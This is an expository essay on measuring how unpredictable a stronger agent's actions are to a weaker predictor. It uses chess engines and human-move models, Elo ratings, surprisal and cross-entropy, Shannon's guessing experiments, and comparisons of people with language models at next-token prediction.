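# Measuring how unpredictable one agent is to another

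## What it means for one agent to be unpredictable to another

A club chess player who tries to predict a strong chess program's next move will usually be wrong, but can easily predict that the program would win a game between them. This pattern seems general. When one agent (a person, a program, a company) is much more capable than another, the weaker one struggles to predict what the stronger one will do next but has much less trouble predicting the outcome. A numerical measure of this unpredictability would be useful, especially to people who supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, because they could track it from one system to the next.

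For chess, we can roughly estimate how often a player would be wrong if he forecast an engine's move by naming his own. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) tested Stockfish, the reigning computer champion, on positions from games between ordinary players on the website Lichess. With its search limited to depths from 1 to 15, Stockfish picked the human's move between 33 and 41 percent of the time, so the player's forecast would be wrong about six times in ten, or a little more. Stockfish might choose differently if it could search deeper, though. The Lichess players also typically had 3 to 10 minutes for a whole game, while someone who only had to forecast could spend an hour on one move.

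The general claim is named after Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer. *Vinge's Law*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, reproduces his account of trying to write about a human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell's rejection letter began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." To know how a much smarter character would think, the author would have to be equally smart. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) wrote that other science-fiction writers had run into "an opaque wall across the future" for the same reason. Vingean uncertainty is a milder and more exact version of the claim. It holds that as the other agent gets smarter, an observer becomes less sure of its actions and more sure of the result it will reach. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* limits the claim to domains too complicated for perfect play.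 This excludes tic-tac-toe, where an attentive adult already plays perfectly and a smarter agent could not play better.

A reader's comment under that entry raises a difficulty about Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Anyone with enough paper could carry out its program by hand and arrive at its exact move. The commenter concedes that this would take an unfeasible amount of time and wonders whether the point is minor. It matters for measuring unpredictability, because Deep Blue is perfectly predictable to someone with the full text of its program and unlimited time, and the club player has neither.

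Vinge distinguished "weak" superhumanity, which is only faster thinking, from a "strong" kind that more speed would not produce. He doubted that a dog's mind, run at high speed through a thousand years of living as a dog, would reach any human insight. Extra time therefore closes some gaps in prediction but perhaps not others, so a measurement has to state how much time the predictor gets.

### The parts of a measurement

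The *predictor* is the agent or model that states in advance what another agent, the *target*, will do. A measurement needs both, along with a set of situations in which the target acts, a list of the actions open to it in each, and a rule about what information and how much time the predictor gets. Changing any of these changes the result, so a claim that an agent is unpredictable is incomplete unless it names the predictor.

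How predictable a person is depends partly on the predictor, as chess programs show. The 2020 version of Stockfish searched possible continuations and scored the resulting positions using rules written by human experts. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source implementation of DeepMind's AlphaZero, guides its search with a neural network trained on games against itself. Both programs look for the best move, which may not be the one a person would play. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg instead trained Leela's kind of network on human games, using 12 million for each of nine rating bands. They also turned off the search because it made the predictions less accurate. These networks, called Maia, matched up to 53 percent of human moves, while Leela matched at most 46 percent and Stockfish at most 41 percent.

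Later predictors have improved on Maia. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) compares four models on 884,049 positions from Lichess games played in 2022. The original Maia predicts 51.6 percent of the moves correctly, its successor Maia-2 predicts 52.0 percent, a larger model called Allie predicts 55.9 percent, and the paper's own Maia-3 predicts 57.1 percent. The players had already made these moves, so the differences in accuracy are due entirely to the predictors.

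The right forecast also depends on the target, even when the predictor stays the same. Maia-2 is a single network that predicts chess moves from the board and the player's rating. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) kept the board and the network the same and changed only the stated rating. It collected more than a million positions in which the forecast shifts from a blunder for weak players to the engine's best move for strong ones. On these positions, Maia-2 predicted the best move about 14 percent of the time for ratings below 1200 and about 89 percent of the time for ratings from 1800 to 1999. Jiao and colleagues chose the positions because they showed this shift, so its size doesn't indicate how much players differ in general. But it does show that a sensible forecast for a novice can be a bad one for an expert facing the same board, so a predictor that gives the same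 forecast for every player will be wrong about some of them.

The choice of situations matters almost as much. All the models that McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg compared predicted moves better when one move was clearly superior, often because it was obvious, such as recapturing a piece. A test full of recaptures would make everyone look predictable. The two studies also cleaned their data differently. Both excluded moves by players with under 30 seconds left, but McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg excluded the first ten half-moves of each game as mostly memorized, while the test set that Monroe and colleagues used excludes the first ten moves. Anyone who puts percentages from the two studies side by side should warn readers of these differences.

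How often a prediction succeeds depends partly on how many actions the predictor has to choose from. A chess position offers about 20 legal moves on average, which Monroe and colleagues call a conservative estimate, and a blind guess among 20 moves is right one time in 20. If the predictor only has to say which piece will move, or whether the move will be a capture, there are fewer possible answers, so the success rate rises even though the predictor understands the target no better.

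Information also measurably affects how well a player's moves can be predicted. People follow plans, and their earlier moves help reveal those plans, even though the current position, with a few details such as castling rights, in principle contains everything a player needs to choose a move. Maia gained about 3 percentage points in accuracy from seeing the previous six moves by each side. Monroe and colleagues found a substantial gain from adding seven past positions and no significant further gain from adding 31.

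### Probabilities, bits and ratings

A predictor can name a single move, or it can give a *probability distribution*, which assigns each legal move a number for how likely the predictor thinks it is. The numbers add up to 1. Suppose the engine has 20 legal moves. The club player gives a probability of 1/2 to a recapture and 1/4 to a check, and divides the remaining 1/4 evenly among the other 18 moves, about 1.4 percent each.

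*Surprisal* turns such a forecast into a score once the engine has moved. It is minus the logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to the action that occurred. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the *bit*:

surprisal = −log₂(p)

A move with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and each halving of the probability adds 1 bit. The club player's surprisal is 1 bit if the engine recaptures, 2 bits if it gives the check, and about 6.2 bits if it plays any one of the other 18 moves. Someone who knew nothing and gave every move 5 percent would have a surprisal of about 4.3 bits whatever the engine played, so a confident forecast can do worse than a uniform one.

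The logarithm also lets us add surprisals over a run of moves instead of multiplying probabilities, whose product soon becomes tiny. Ten moves in a row, each with a forecast probability of 1/2, have a joint probability of 1 in 1,024 and a total surprisal of 10 bits. The average surprisal per move, over many moves, is the predictor's *cross-entropy*.

Capability needs a scale of its own, and chess has a good one. The Elo system, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, gives each player a number on the basis of results alone. Monroe and colleagues put the human range at roughly 500 for weak players to 3000 for the strongest. The difference between two ratings yields an *expected score*, in which a win counts 1, a draw 1/2 and a loss 0. In the form that Glickman and Doan (2025), in *The US Chess Rating system*, specify for American tournaments, the weaker side's expected score is

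1 / (1 + 10^(gap/400))

where the gap is the stronger player's rating minus the weaker player's. Equal players expect 0.5 each. The weaker side expects 0.36 at a gap of 100 points, 0.24 at 200, 0.09 at 400 and 0.01 at 800. Chance's *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess* puts the 400-point case as odds: the stronger player is ten times as likely to win. After an event a rating goes up or down in proportion to the difference between the actual and the expected score, and it moves less for players with a long record.

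This formula covers the easy half of Vingean uncertainty. We can use it to forecast results, often with great confidence, without any information about moves. A *capability gap* is a difference in measured performance on the same tasks, and in chess we can state it in Elo points.

The curve is a convention that fits results well. For players with eight or fewer rated games, Glickman and Doan instead use a straight line, on which the weaker side's expected score falls to zero at a 400-point gap. Ratings have meaning only among players linked by games. *The latest CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (14th March)* (2026) shows Stockfish 18 at 4103, on a list where engines play only other engines, at a variant of chess with a shuffled starting position. A club player's rating of 1700 comes from a separate pool, so it would be meaningless to apply the formula to the difference, which would give the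 player about one chance in a million.

A rating also reflects what an agent did, which may be less than it could do. When Jiao and colleagues retrained only the last layer of Maia-2, the share of their selected positions in which it chose the best move at the lowest ratings rose from 14 to 83 percent. The network already contained most of what it needed to choose the stronger move. If the predictor or the target is a model that imitates weaker players, its moves are a poor measure of its capability.

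### What a gauge of the capability gap should do

One family of measures records, in bits, how much the target's actions surprise the predictor. Another counts how often the predictor correctly predicts the target's move. A third measures how small a share of the possible outcomes would have served the target's goal at least as well as the one it achieved. The best-known measure of this third kind is *optimization power*.

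Any of these measures should be read as a capability gap only if it is zero between equally capable agents, rises as the gap grows, and is unaffected by randomness or differences in style. These conditions are hard to meet, and the chess data already show where problems will arise.

Agents of similar skill often choose different moves. The Maia networks for chess players rated around 1100 and around 1300 chose the same move 79 percent of the time. The 200-point rating gap is far too small to explain the other 21 percent, so a raw count of the moves one agent fails to predict would be above zero even if the two agents were equally skilled.

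A chess engine's strength is not a reliable guide to how well a person can predict its moves. Stockfish at depths 11, 13 and 15 varies considerably in playing strength, yet McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that the three versions matched human moves almost equally often. Depth 5 matched human moves less often than depth 1 did. A person who predicted that the engine would play the move he would choose himself would be right about equally often against the three stronger versions, and could not tell from his misses which was strongest.

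Randomness is the simplest way for an agent to get a misleadingly high score on a measure of unpredictability. No predictor could reliably guess the moves of a program that chose them by rolling dice, but that program would lose nearly every game. The moves of strong programs are partly random too. Monroe and colleagues point out that no model could fully match the moves in Leela's training games, partly because Leela generates them with some randomness and partly because some positions have several best moves.

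Style also affects disagreement, and is harder to remove. In McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg's comparison, the strongest version of Leela agreed with depth-15 Stockfish on 47 percent of moves, but with the Maia network for 1100-rated players, who are well below the Lichess average, on 57 percent. Leela and Maia share a network design, which may be part of the reason. If disagreement measured the gap in capability, Leela would be closer to a weak amateur than to another top engine.

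## The predictor's surprise, measured in bits

A predictor can be lucky or unlucky on any one move, so we usually judge it by its cross-entropy, or average surprisal. If the target plays n moves, and the predictor gave them the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, then

cross-entropy = −(log₂ p₁ + log₂ p₂ + … + log₂ pₙ) / n

Bits are hard to picture, so people who build language models often report *perplexity* instead:

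perplexity = 2^(cross-entropy)

A perplexity of 8 means that the predictor did as well as someone who always narrowed the choice to eight moves, including the one the agent made, and considered each equally likely.

Suppose a predictor gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.01 to the three moves an engine then plays. The surprisals are 1, 2 and 6.64 bits. They average 3.21 bits, for a perplexity of about 9.3.

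The third move accounts for more than two thirds of the total. If the predictor had given it a probability of 0.05, the perplexity would be only 5.4. At 0.001, the perplexity would be 20, the same as guessing evenly among 20 legal moves, even though this predictor predicted the other two moves well. At zero, the surprisal is infinite, and no later success can bring the average back down. A cross-entropy over a few moves therefore mostly reflects the worst misses, so it helps to report the median surprisal (here 2 bits) beside it.

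### Why the score is a logarithm

The advantage of this scoring rule is that a predictor gets the best expected score by stating exactly what it believes, although the penalty for one bad miss seems harsh.

Take a club player who thinks there is a 70 percent chance that the engine will recapture a piece. If he announces a probability of q, he should expect a surprisal of

−0.7 log₂ q − 0.3 log₂(1 − q)

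This comes to 0.88 bits if he announces his real belief of 0.7, 1.10 bits if he exaggerates to 0.9, and 1.00 bits if he hedges at 0.5. It is lowest where 0.7/q equals 0.3/(1 − q), which happens only at q = 0.7.

A simpler rule might give him points equal to the probability he assigned to what happened. With the same beliefs, he would expect 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q points, which is highest at q = 1. He should therefore claim to be certain whenever he thinks one outcome is more likely, and we could no longer learn from his stated probabilities how sure he was.

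### Calibration without knowledge

A predictor is *calibrated* if the things it calls 70 percent likely happen 70 percent of the time, and so on for every other percentage it uses. Even someone who knows only the rules of chess can be calibrated, so calibration alone doesn't make a good predictor. Facing 20 legal moves, he gives each of them 5 percent. The player makes exactly one of the 20, so the events he calls 5 percent likely happen 5 percent of the time. He would make the same forecast whether he was watching a beginner or Stockfish.

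A tiny change in a forecast can also ruin its calibration. For a coin that lands heads 99 percent of the time, a forecast of 50 percent for each side is calibrated, because outcomes given a 50 percent chance happen half the time. A forecast of 49.9 percent heads and 50.1 percent tails is very badly calibrated, because the outcome given a 49.9 percent chance happens 99 percent of the time. Yet the two forecasts have nearly the same cross-entropy, at 1.000 and 1.003 bits.

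We can try to repair this by comparing how surprised the predictor was with how surprised it expected to be. To get the expected surprisal, multiply the surprisal of each possible move by the probability the predictor gave that move, and add up the results. This is the entropy of the predictor's own forecast, written H(p). The comparison is then

surprisal − H(p) = −log₂ p(move played) − H(p)

A positive average means the predictor is overconfident, because events surprise it more than it expected, and a negative average means it is underconfident. The chess player gave 1/2 to a recapture, 1/4 to a check, and divided the rest among 18 other moves, so his forecast has an entropy of 2.54 bits. Subtracting that from his surprise gives −1.54 bits if the engine recaptures and +3.63 bits if it plays one of the 18. The formula also gives nearly the same result for the two coin forecasts, since the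 second now averages only 0.003 bits from zero.

One objection is that the formula misjudges single events. Someone who correctly gives the coin a 99 percent chance of heads looks slightly underconfident every time it lands heads and wildly overconfident, by 6.6 bits, when it lands tails. Averaging over many tosses removes this problem but leaves a worse one. Say an engine has three options in a position that keeps recurring, and plays A 60 percent of the time, B 30 percent and C 10 percent. Here are four forecasts:

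| Forecast for A, B and C (percent) | Average surprisal (bits) | Entropy of the forecast (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 60, 30, 10 | 1.30 | 1.30 |
| 45, 45, 10 | 1.37 | 1.37 |
| 57, 19, 24 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 33.3 each | 1.58 | 1.58 |

The difference is zero or nearly zero in every row. The 45-45-10 forecast is calibrated in the ordinary sense, because the true frequencies of A and B average 45 percent. The 57-19-24 forecast is miscalibrated (it gives C more than twice its true frequency), but its errors happen to cancel. But the average surprisal separates the four forecasts, with the true frequencies ranked first and the blind guess last.

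We need cross-entropy to measure foresight, and can use calibration to check whether the predictor's probabilities match how often the moves occur. A calibrated predictor's average surprisal equals the average entropy of its forecasts, so a calibrated player can say in advance how surprised he will be, on average, even by an opponent whose moves he can't guess.

### Two bits per move

Maia-3 is a neural network that predicts human chess moves. For the version with 5 million parameters (the network's adjustable numbers), Monroe and colleagues report a "policy loss" of 1.387, which is the network's cross-entropy on the moves people played. The paper doesn't state the base of the logarithm, but machine-learning software normally uses natural logarithms, whose unit, the *nat*, is about 1.44 bits. On that assumption, the cross-entropy is 2.0 bits per move and the perplexity is 4. If the base were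 2, the perplexity would be only 2.6, so comparing figures from different papers requires knowing the base each one uses.

Guessing blindly among 20 moves gives a surprise of 4.3 bits per move. What the network has learned about chess players lowers this by about 2.3 bits, to 2 bits, which is equivalent to guessing among four moves. Over 40 moves by one player, 2 bits per move add up to 80 bits, so the network would typically give the exact sequence a chance of about one in a million billion billion. Some of this surprise comes from the players' own inconsistency, and no predictor could remove that part.

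Small differences in cross-entropy also add up. A version with 3 million parameters has a loss of 1.419, only 0.05 bits per move worse than the larger network. But over 40 moves, the larger network would typically give the actual sequence about 3.6 times the probability that the smaller one does.

### Move 37

The most famous number for an unpredictable move comes from Go. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, winner of 18 world titles, by four games to one. According to Google DeepMind (2026), professional commentators at first thought its 37th move in the second game was a mistake, but about a hundred moves later the stone turned out to be exactly where AlphaGo needed it.

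After the match, DeepMind wrote on Google's blog that the chance of the move "being played by a human" was 1 in 10,000, a surprisal of 13.3 bits. Google DeepMind's web page *AlphaGo* gives the same figure as the move's chance of "being used", without specifying by whom, so a reader could easily conclude that AlphaGo itself had been very unlikely to choose the move. Fan Hui, the European champion who lost 5–0 to AlphaGo in 2015, is clearer. In a statement on Google Arts & Culture, he attributes the figure to AlphaGo's own calculations of how likely "a player" was to select the move.

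AlphaGo could make this estimate because it had learned from thousands of games between human experts. The predictor was therefore a model of human players, while the target was AlphaGo itself. The 13.3 bits measure how unlikely a human would have been to choose the move, according to that model. They don't measure how likely AlphaGo was to play it or what probability Lee would have given it. Lee knew that his opponent was a program and might have allowed for some strange moves.

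The estimate predicted AlphaGo's choice worse than a uniform guess. A Go board has 361 points, and about 325 are still empty at move 37. Someone who gave each empty point an equal probability would have a surprisal of about 8.3 bits, 5 bits less than the model of human players had.

The 13.3 bits are not a sign of superhuman skill, though. DeepMind's account gives the same probability of 1 in 10,000 for a human move, Lee's move 78 in the fourth game, which led to his only win. A terrible blunder could also have the same surprisal. People picked out these two moves afterwards because they were extraordinary, and if one side makes 100 moves in a game, a single surprisal of 13.3 bits adds only 0.13 bits to its average. We would need the model's surprisal on all of AlphaGo's moves to measure how unpredictable it was.

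### Getting probabilities out of people

A person's cross-entropy is much harder to measure than Maia's or AlphaGo's, because people don't produce a probability for every legal move as those models do. Most of the work on this problem uses written text, where the predictor guesses the next letter or word and the target is whoever wrote the passage.

Claude Shannon's *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951) uses a guessing game in which a player sees the beginning of an unfamiliar passage and guesses the next character, which can be any of 26 letters or a space. In the simplest version, the player gets one guess, learns the right answer and goes on to the next character. One player got 89 of 129 characters right, and most errors came at the beginnings of words and syllables, where many continuations were still possible.

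In a second version, the player keeps guessing each character until he is right, and the experimenter records the number of guesses. In a passage of 102 characters, a player needed one guess 79 times, two guesses 8 times, and more than five guesses only 8 times. Shannon observed that this list of numbers contains all the information in the passage, because an identical twin of the player, who would make the same guesses in the same order, could use it to reconstruct the text. The entropy of the text therefore cannot be higher than the entropy of the numbers.

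To get figures in bits, Shannon took 100 samples from a biography of Thomas Jefferson. When the player could see about 100 preceding letters, his first guess was right 80 times out of 100. Write q₁ for the share of characters he got on the first guess, q₂ for the share he got on the second, and so on up to q₂₇. Shannon proved that the entropy per character lies between

(q₁ − q₂) log₂ 1 + 2(q₂ − q₃) log₂ 2 + 3(q₃ − q₄) log₂ 3 + …

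and

−(q₁ log₂ q₁ + q₂ log₂ q₂ + q₃ log₂ q₃ + …)

The upper bound is the cross-entropy of a predictor who always gives probability q₁ to his first guess, q₂ to his second, and so on. The lower bound would be exact if all the characters that could come next were equally likely at each point in the text. With about 100 letters of context, the lower bound was 0.6 bits per character and the upper bound was 1.3.

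Shannon wanted to know how predictable English would be to an ideal predictor, so the lower bound doesn't measure human skill. He proved it only for an ideal predictor, though rough calculations persuaded him that it held for his human players too. The upper bound is closer to the measure we want for a human predictor, but it is somewhat uncertain. The computer scientist Matt Mahoney recalculated it from Shannon's 100 trials and got 1.24 bits from the raw counts and 1.43 after smoothing out their irregularities.

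A perplexity needs a unit, such as per character or per word. A reader with a cross-entropy of 1.3 bits per character has a perplexity of about 2.5 per character. An average English word has 4.5 letters, plus a space, so the same reader has a cross-entropy of about 7.2 bits per word and a perplexity of about 140 per word.

A more basic weakness is that the order of a person's guesses doesn't show how confident he was in them. After a Q, a reader is almost certain that the next letter is U, but at the start of a sentence he may think T only a little more likely than A. Shannon's game records both U and T as first guesses, so a player who knew the difference would get the same result as one who didn't. Cover and King (1978) point out in *A Convergent Gambling Estimate of the Entropy of English* that Shannon's bounds therefore wouldn't generally converge on the true entropy, however long the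 game went on.

Their solution was to make people bet. The player divides his capital among the 27 possible characters, and the casino pays 27 times whatever he put on the right one. If he puts a fraction b of his capital on it, his capital is multiplied by 27b. After n characters, a player who started with one dollar has

27ⁿ × b₁ × b₂ × … × bₙ dollars

Taking logarithms and dividing by n gives the player's cross-entropy directly:

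cross-entropy = log₂ 27 − (log₂ of final capital) / n

A player who spreads his money evenly over the 27 characters ends up with the dollar he started with, so his cross-entropy is log₂ 27, or 4.75 bits. If he doubles his money with each character, his cross-entropy is 3.75 bits. A player who bet everything on the character he thinks most likely each time would soon lose it all. Because the winnings compound, he should bet in proportion to his real probabilities if he wants his capital to grow as fast as possible in the long run. This gives him the same incentive for honesty as the logarithmic score.

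Cover and King used the same Jefferson biography. Individual bettors had cross-entropies between 1.29 and 1.90 bits per character, and a weighted combination of their bets reached 1.25. Individuals varied widely, so it would be misleading to speak of "the" human predictor. The betting method would suit chess well, since a bettor could reasonably divide a stake among 20 legal moves.

Betting on every option is impractical when there are tens of thousands. Language models predict text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and GPT-2, a model from 2019, chooses among about 50,000. *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) used two games to compare people with language models on OpenWebText, a collection of web text.

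In the first experiment, people guessed the most likely next token. Sixty people made 18,530 guesses and were right 29 percent of the time on average, against 56 percent for GPT-3, a much larger model. Even the smallest model tested, with 125 million parameters, beat every player. Practice didn't help much. Seven people made more than 500 guesses each, which took roughly five hours, and still scored between 26 and 32 percent. The task may be hard partly because tokens often break words at odd places. When Shlegeris and colleagues counted only tokens that were whole words, the gap between people and models shrank considerably.

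The second game was meant to recover people's probabilities. It showed 54 participants a passage and two candidate tokens, one that really came next and one that the smallest GPT-2 had generated. They had to say how likely it was that the first candidate was the real one, choosing from 11 values between 1 and 99 percent. Their answers give ratios, such as "this token is four times as likely as that one". If we knew how much likelier or less likely a person thought every token x was than the real token y, we could compute the probability h(y) that he gave to y:

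h(y) = 1 / (the sum over all tokens x of h(x)/h(y))

That would take 50,000 questions for each passage. The researchers instead asked about roughly ten tokens and gave more weight to those that GPT-2 rarely generates, to make up for how seldom they were sampled.

A clever player could spoil this by taking into account that GPT-2 generated the decoy. If he believed that GPT-2's tokens were indistinguishable from real ones, he should answer 50 percent every time, which would reveal nothing about the text. Shlegeris and colleagues got around this with a reward that multiplied the logarithm of the probability the player gave to the right token by GPT-2's probability of generating that token. Suppose the tokens are x and y, the player's probabilities for them as the next token are h(x) and h(y), and GPT-2's are g(x) and g(y). The chance that x is real and y is the decoy is proportional to h(x)g(y),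 and multiplying by g(x) gives h(x)g(x)g(y). If y is real and x is the decoy, the product is h(y)g(x)g(y). The factor g(x)g(y) appears in both and cancels, so the player's best answer for the probability that x is real is h(x)/(h(x) + h(y)), whatever he thinks of GPT-2.

People did worse than the smallest GPT-2, which has 117 million parameters, but several problems weaken this evidence. Some players found the scoring hard to understand, and the researchers think poor calibration, rather than poor knowledge of language, probably explains part of the result. The calculation also assumes that all participants share one set of probabilities, and it uses only 120 passages. However, having so few tokens per passage makes any predictor look better than it is, by up to about half a bit in the researchers' tests on language models, so people's true cross-entropy could be even higher.

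Earlier attempts to measure human perplexity without asking for probabilities gave unreliable results. Shlegeris and colleagues trace a widely repeated claim that humans have a perplexity of about 12 per word to a 2017 study in which people rated how human sentences sounded, from 0 to 3, without predicting any words. The study fitted a curve relating language models' perplexities to the ratings of their sentences, then extrapolated far beyond the data to the rating of human writing.

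The token games also don't show that GPT-2 understands text better than people do, because a low cross-entropy on web text measures only skill at predicting web text. People write far more coherently than GPT-2. A writer needs only one good continuation, while a predictor has to weigh all the plausible ones. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) adds that the models may win because they store more general knowledge than any human, and that a good next-token predictor may still plan badly.

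Readers' expectations about the next word affect how they read. Because people are hard to question, psychologists who study reading have tried using a language model's probabilities in place of those expectations. Oh and Linzen (2026) argue that these probabilities have become less useful for explaining how people read as models have improved in the last few years, because the models now predict the next word far better than readers can. A strong model's surprisal would therefore understate how much a person is surprised. To stand in for a human predictor, a model would need to be trained on people's own forecasts, much as Maia was trained on people's own moves.

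## Separating the target's randomness from the predictor's shortfall

A predictor's cross-entropy mixes how erratically the target chooses with how badly the predictor forecasts those choices. A little algebra separates the two. Suppose that in some position the target plays move a with probability q(a), and the predictor gave that move the probability p(a). Over many visits to the position, the average surprisal is

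cross-entropy = −Σ q(a) log₂ p(a)

where Σ means a sum over all the legal moves. Because −log₂ p(a) equals −log₂ q(a) + log₂ (q(a)/p(a)), we can rewrite this as

cross-entropy = −Σ q(a) log₂ q(a) + Σ q(a) log₂ (q(a)/p(a))

The first sum is the *target entropy*. It depends only on the target's own probabilities, so no forecast can change it. The second is the *excess cross-entropy*, also called the Kullback-Leibler divergence. It is zero if the predictor's probabilities match the target's and positive otherwise, because stating the true probabilities gives the best average score.

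The engine that played A 60 percent of the time, B 30 percent and C 10 percent has a target entropy of 1.30 bits. The excess is zero for the 60-30-10 forecast, 0.07 bits for 45-45-10, 0.12 for 57-19-24 and 0.29 for the blind guess. Even for the blind guess, most of the surprise therefore comes from the engine's randomness.

A predictor can have the same log loss, 2 bits a move, on two targets for different reasons. The first target picks evenly among four moves, and the predictor knows this and gives each a probability of 1/4, so the target entropy is 2 bits and the excess is zero. The second is a deterministic chess engine, and the predictor gives each move it plays a probability of 1/4, so the target entropy is zero and the excess is 2 bits. Only the engine's 2 bits can reflect a capability gap, because nobody could have forecast the first target any better. Even those 2 bits may not reflect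 one, since the predictor may be just as good at chess as the engine but not know which openings it prefers.

The split also depends on what the predictor sees. Suppose half of all players always answer a certain position with move A, and the other half always answer with B. If the predictor doesn't know who is playing, the target is in effect a random member of the group, and the move has an entropy of 1 bit. Once the predictor knows the player's name and habits, the entropy is zero, even though the players haven't changed.

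### Noisy players and sophisticated players

Monroe and colleagues use this distinction to explain an odd pattern in Maia-3's results. At low and intermediate ratings, its accuracy seems to level off around 50 percent. Making the network larger improves its predictions of strong play several times more than its predictions of weak play. For very strong players, Maia-3 beats earlier models that don't search by up to 5 percentage points, while on the whole test set it beats the previous best model by 1.2 points.

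Their explanation is that weak players are easy to model but inconsistent. A small network already learns most of what is predictable about their moves, and the rest is noise. Strong players are more consistent, but their reasons for moving are more sophisticated, so a better model improves the predictions more. In the terms used here, weak play has higher target entropy and leaves less excess than strong play. If this is right, a weak player and a strong one could have the same cross-entropy, with more of the weak player's coming from target entropy.

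This account fits the effect of showing the network past positions, which raised a small version's accuracy from 54.0 to 55.4 percent, with most of the gain at low ratings. The researchers suggest that the earlier moves reveal something about the player, which makes some of the apparent randomness predictable.

Monroe and colleagues offer this as an interpretation, and they didn't measure the players' entropy directly. Accuracy could also level off because networks of this kind all miss some of the same patterns. An accuracy of 50 percent doesn't determine the entropy either. The best possible predictor is right half the time against a player who chooses between two moves by tossing a coin, and also against one who plays his favorite move half the time and otherwise picks evenly among 19 others. The first player has an entropy of 1 bit and the second has 3.1 bits.

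They also leave open what happens at the highest ratings. If stronger players are more consistent, the highest achievable accuracy should keep rising with rating, but Maia-3's accuracy drops above 2600. The drop may be due more to the network than to the players. The training procedure sorted games into 22 rating bins and tried to draw equally from each. Most bins covered 100 points, but a single bin held everyone above 2600, so the network trained on relatively few games from any particular level of elite play.

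### Estimating the target's own entropy

The *noise ceiling* is the best score any predictor could reach against a noisy target. For accuracy, it is the average probability of the target's most likely move, which is 25 percent for the target that picks evenly among four moves and 100 percent for the deterministic engine. To find the ceiling, or subtract the target entropy from a cross-entropy, we need to know how random the target is.

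If the target is a program, we can run it repeatedly on the same position and count its moves. With too few runs, we will tend to underestimate its entropy, and a single run always gives an entropy of zero. Suppose we run the target that picks evenly among four moves only four times. It will usually repeat at least one move, and the entropy of the observed frequencies will average 1.32 bits instead of 2. We would then attribute the missing 0.68 bits to the predictor's shortfall, when they came from the target's randomness.

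We also have to decide what to hold fixed between runs. Programs generate random numbers from a starting value called a *seed*, so a program restarted with the same seed repeats its moves exactly. But a program that keeps a memory of earlier runs is never in quite the same situation twice.

For some programs, we can read the move probabilities directly instead of rerunning the program. *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020) calculates the entropy of opening sequences from AlphaZero's *prior*, the probabilities its network gives to moves before any search, and converts that entropy into an average number of candidate moves per turn. This is quick, but AlphaZero normally searches before it moves. The search may strongly favor one move that the prior rated no higher than several others, so the entropy of the prior may differ from the entropy of AlphaZero's play.

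People remember what they did last time, so instead of giving one person the same choice repeatedly, we can study situations that many people have faced. *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2019) did this with 23,137 choices that people made in 486 simple games, or about 48 choices per game. Each player had three possible actions and knew the payoffs. The researchers made a table of the most common choice in each game, then tested it on choices they had held back. With enough data, no predictor that uses only the payoffs can do better than such a table.

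In 359 of the games, blind guessing would be wrong 67 percent of the time. An established model of how people reason about each other was wrong 49 percent of the time, and the table 41 percent. In an overlapping set of 175 games, where one action had a much higher payoff than the others against an opponent who chose at random, the model was wrong 28 percent of the time and the table 27 percent. Without the table, we couldn't have known that the model could improve by 8 percentage points in the first set but hardly at all in the second.

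This would be hard to do in chess. Positions rarely recur after the opening, and a table with one observation per position is useless. The positions that do recur are mostly openings, which players have often memorized. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024), which introduced the predictor Allie, reports that people's moves become more predictable as the game goes on, so an entropy measured in the opening wouldn't apply to the rest of the game.

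Pooling people causes another error, because it counts their stable differences as randomness. Neuroscientists can make a similar error when they estimate the noise ceiling, which is the best score a model could get at predicting noisy recordings of brain activity. If the signal and the noise have equal variance, even a perfect model's predictions will have a correlation of only 0.71 with a single recording. Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*, show that the common ways of estimating the ceiling set it too low in various settings. One of them sets it too low when the repeated recordings come from different people, because it treats consistent differences between those people as noise. Chess players also differ consistently. Monroe and colleagues cite earlier work that identified individual players from a few of their games, and other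 work that predicted players' moves better after tuning a network to each player.

If we can't rerun the target or find enough repeats, we can use the best available predictor to set an upper limit on the target entropy. The predictor's excess can't be negative, so its cross-entropy is at least as high as the target entropy. Maia-3's cross-entropy is roughly 2 bits per move, so the players' target entropy, given the network's input, is at most roughly 2 bits per move.

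We don't know how far below this limit the true figure lies, because any pattern that the best predictor misses will look like randomness in the target. Fudenberg and colleagues make this objection to benchmarks that rely on a machine-learning algorithm, which may itself fall short by an unknown amount. A flexible model trained on a whole group also reveals nothing about individuals, a limitation that *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024) acknowledges in its own benchmark for people's economic choices. The method works worst when the target is far stronger than every available predictor. A deterministic engine that nobody can forecast would look random, and we would conclude that there was no gap.

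We don't need the target entropy to compare two predictors on the same moves, because it is the same for both and cancels when we subtract one cross-entropy from the other. The 0.05 bits per move between the 3- and 5-million-parameter versions of Maia-3 are therefore entirely a difference in excess. Subtracting the best predictor's cross-entropy from the club player's gives a minimum for the club player's excess. But the target entropy doesn't cancel when we compare one predictor's results on two different targets, which we would have to do to track the gap from one AI system to the next.

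### An agent that nobody can predict

People are bad at being random even when they try. Fudenberg and colleagues paid people to write strings of eight coin flips that a computer couldn't identify as human, and collected 21,975 of them. The first seven flips still helped to predict the eighth, partly because people expect a run of heads to be followed by tails.

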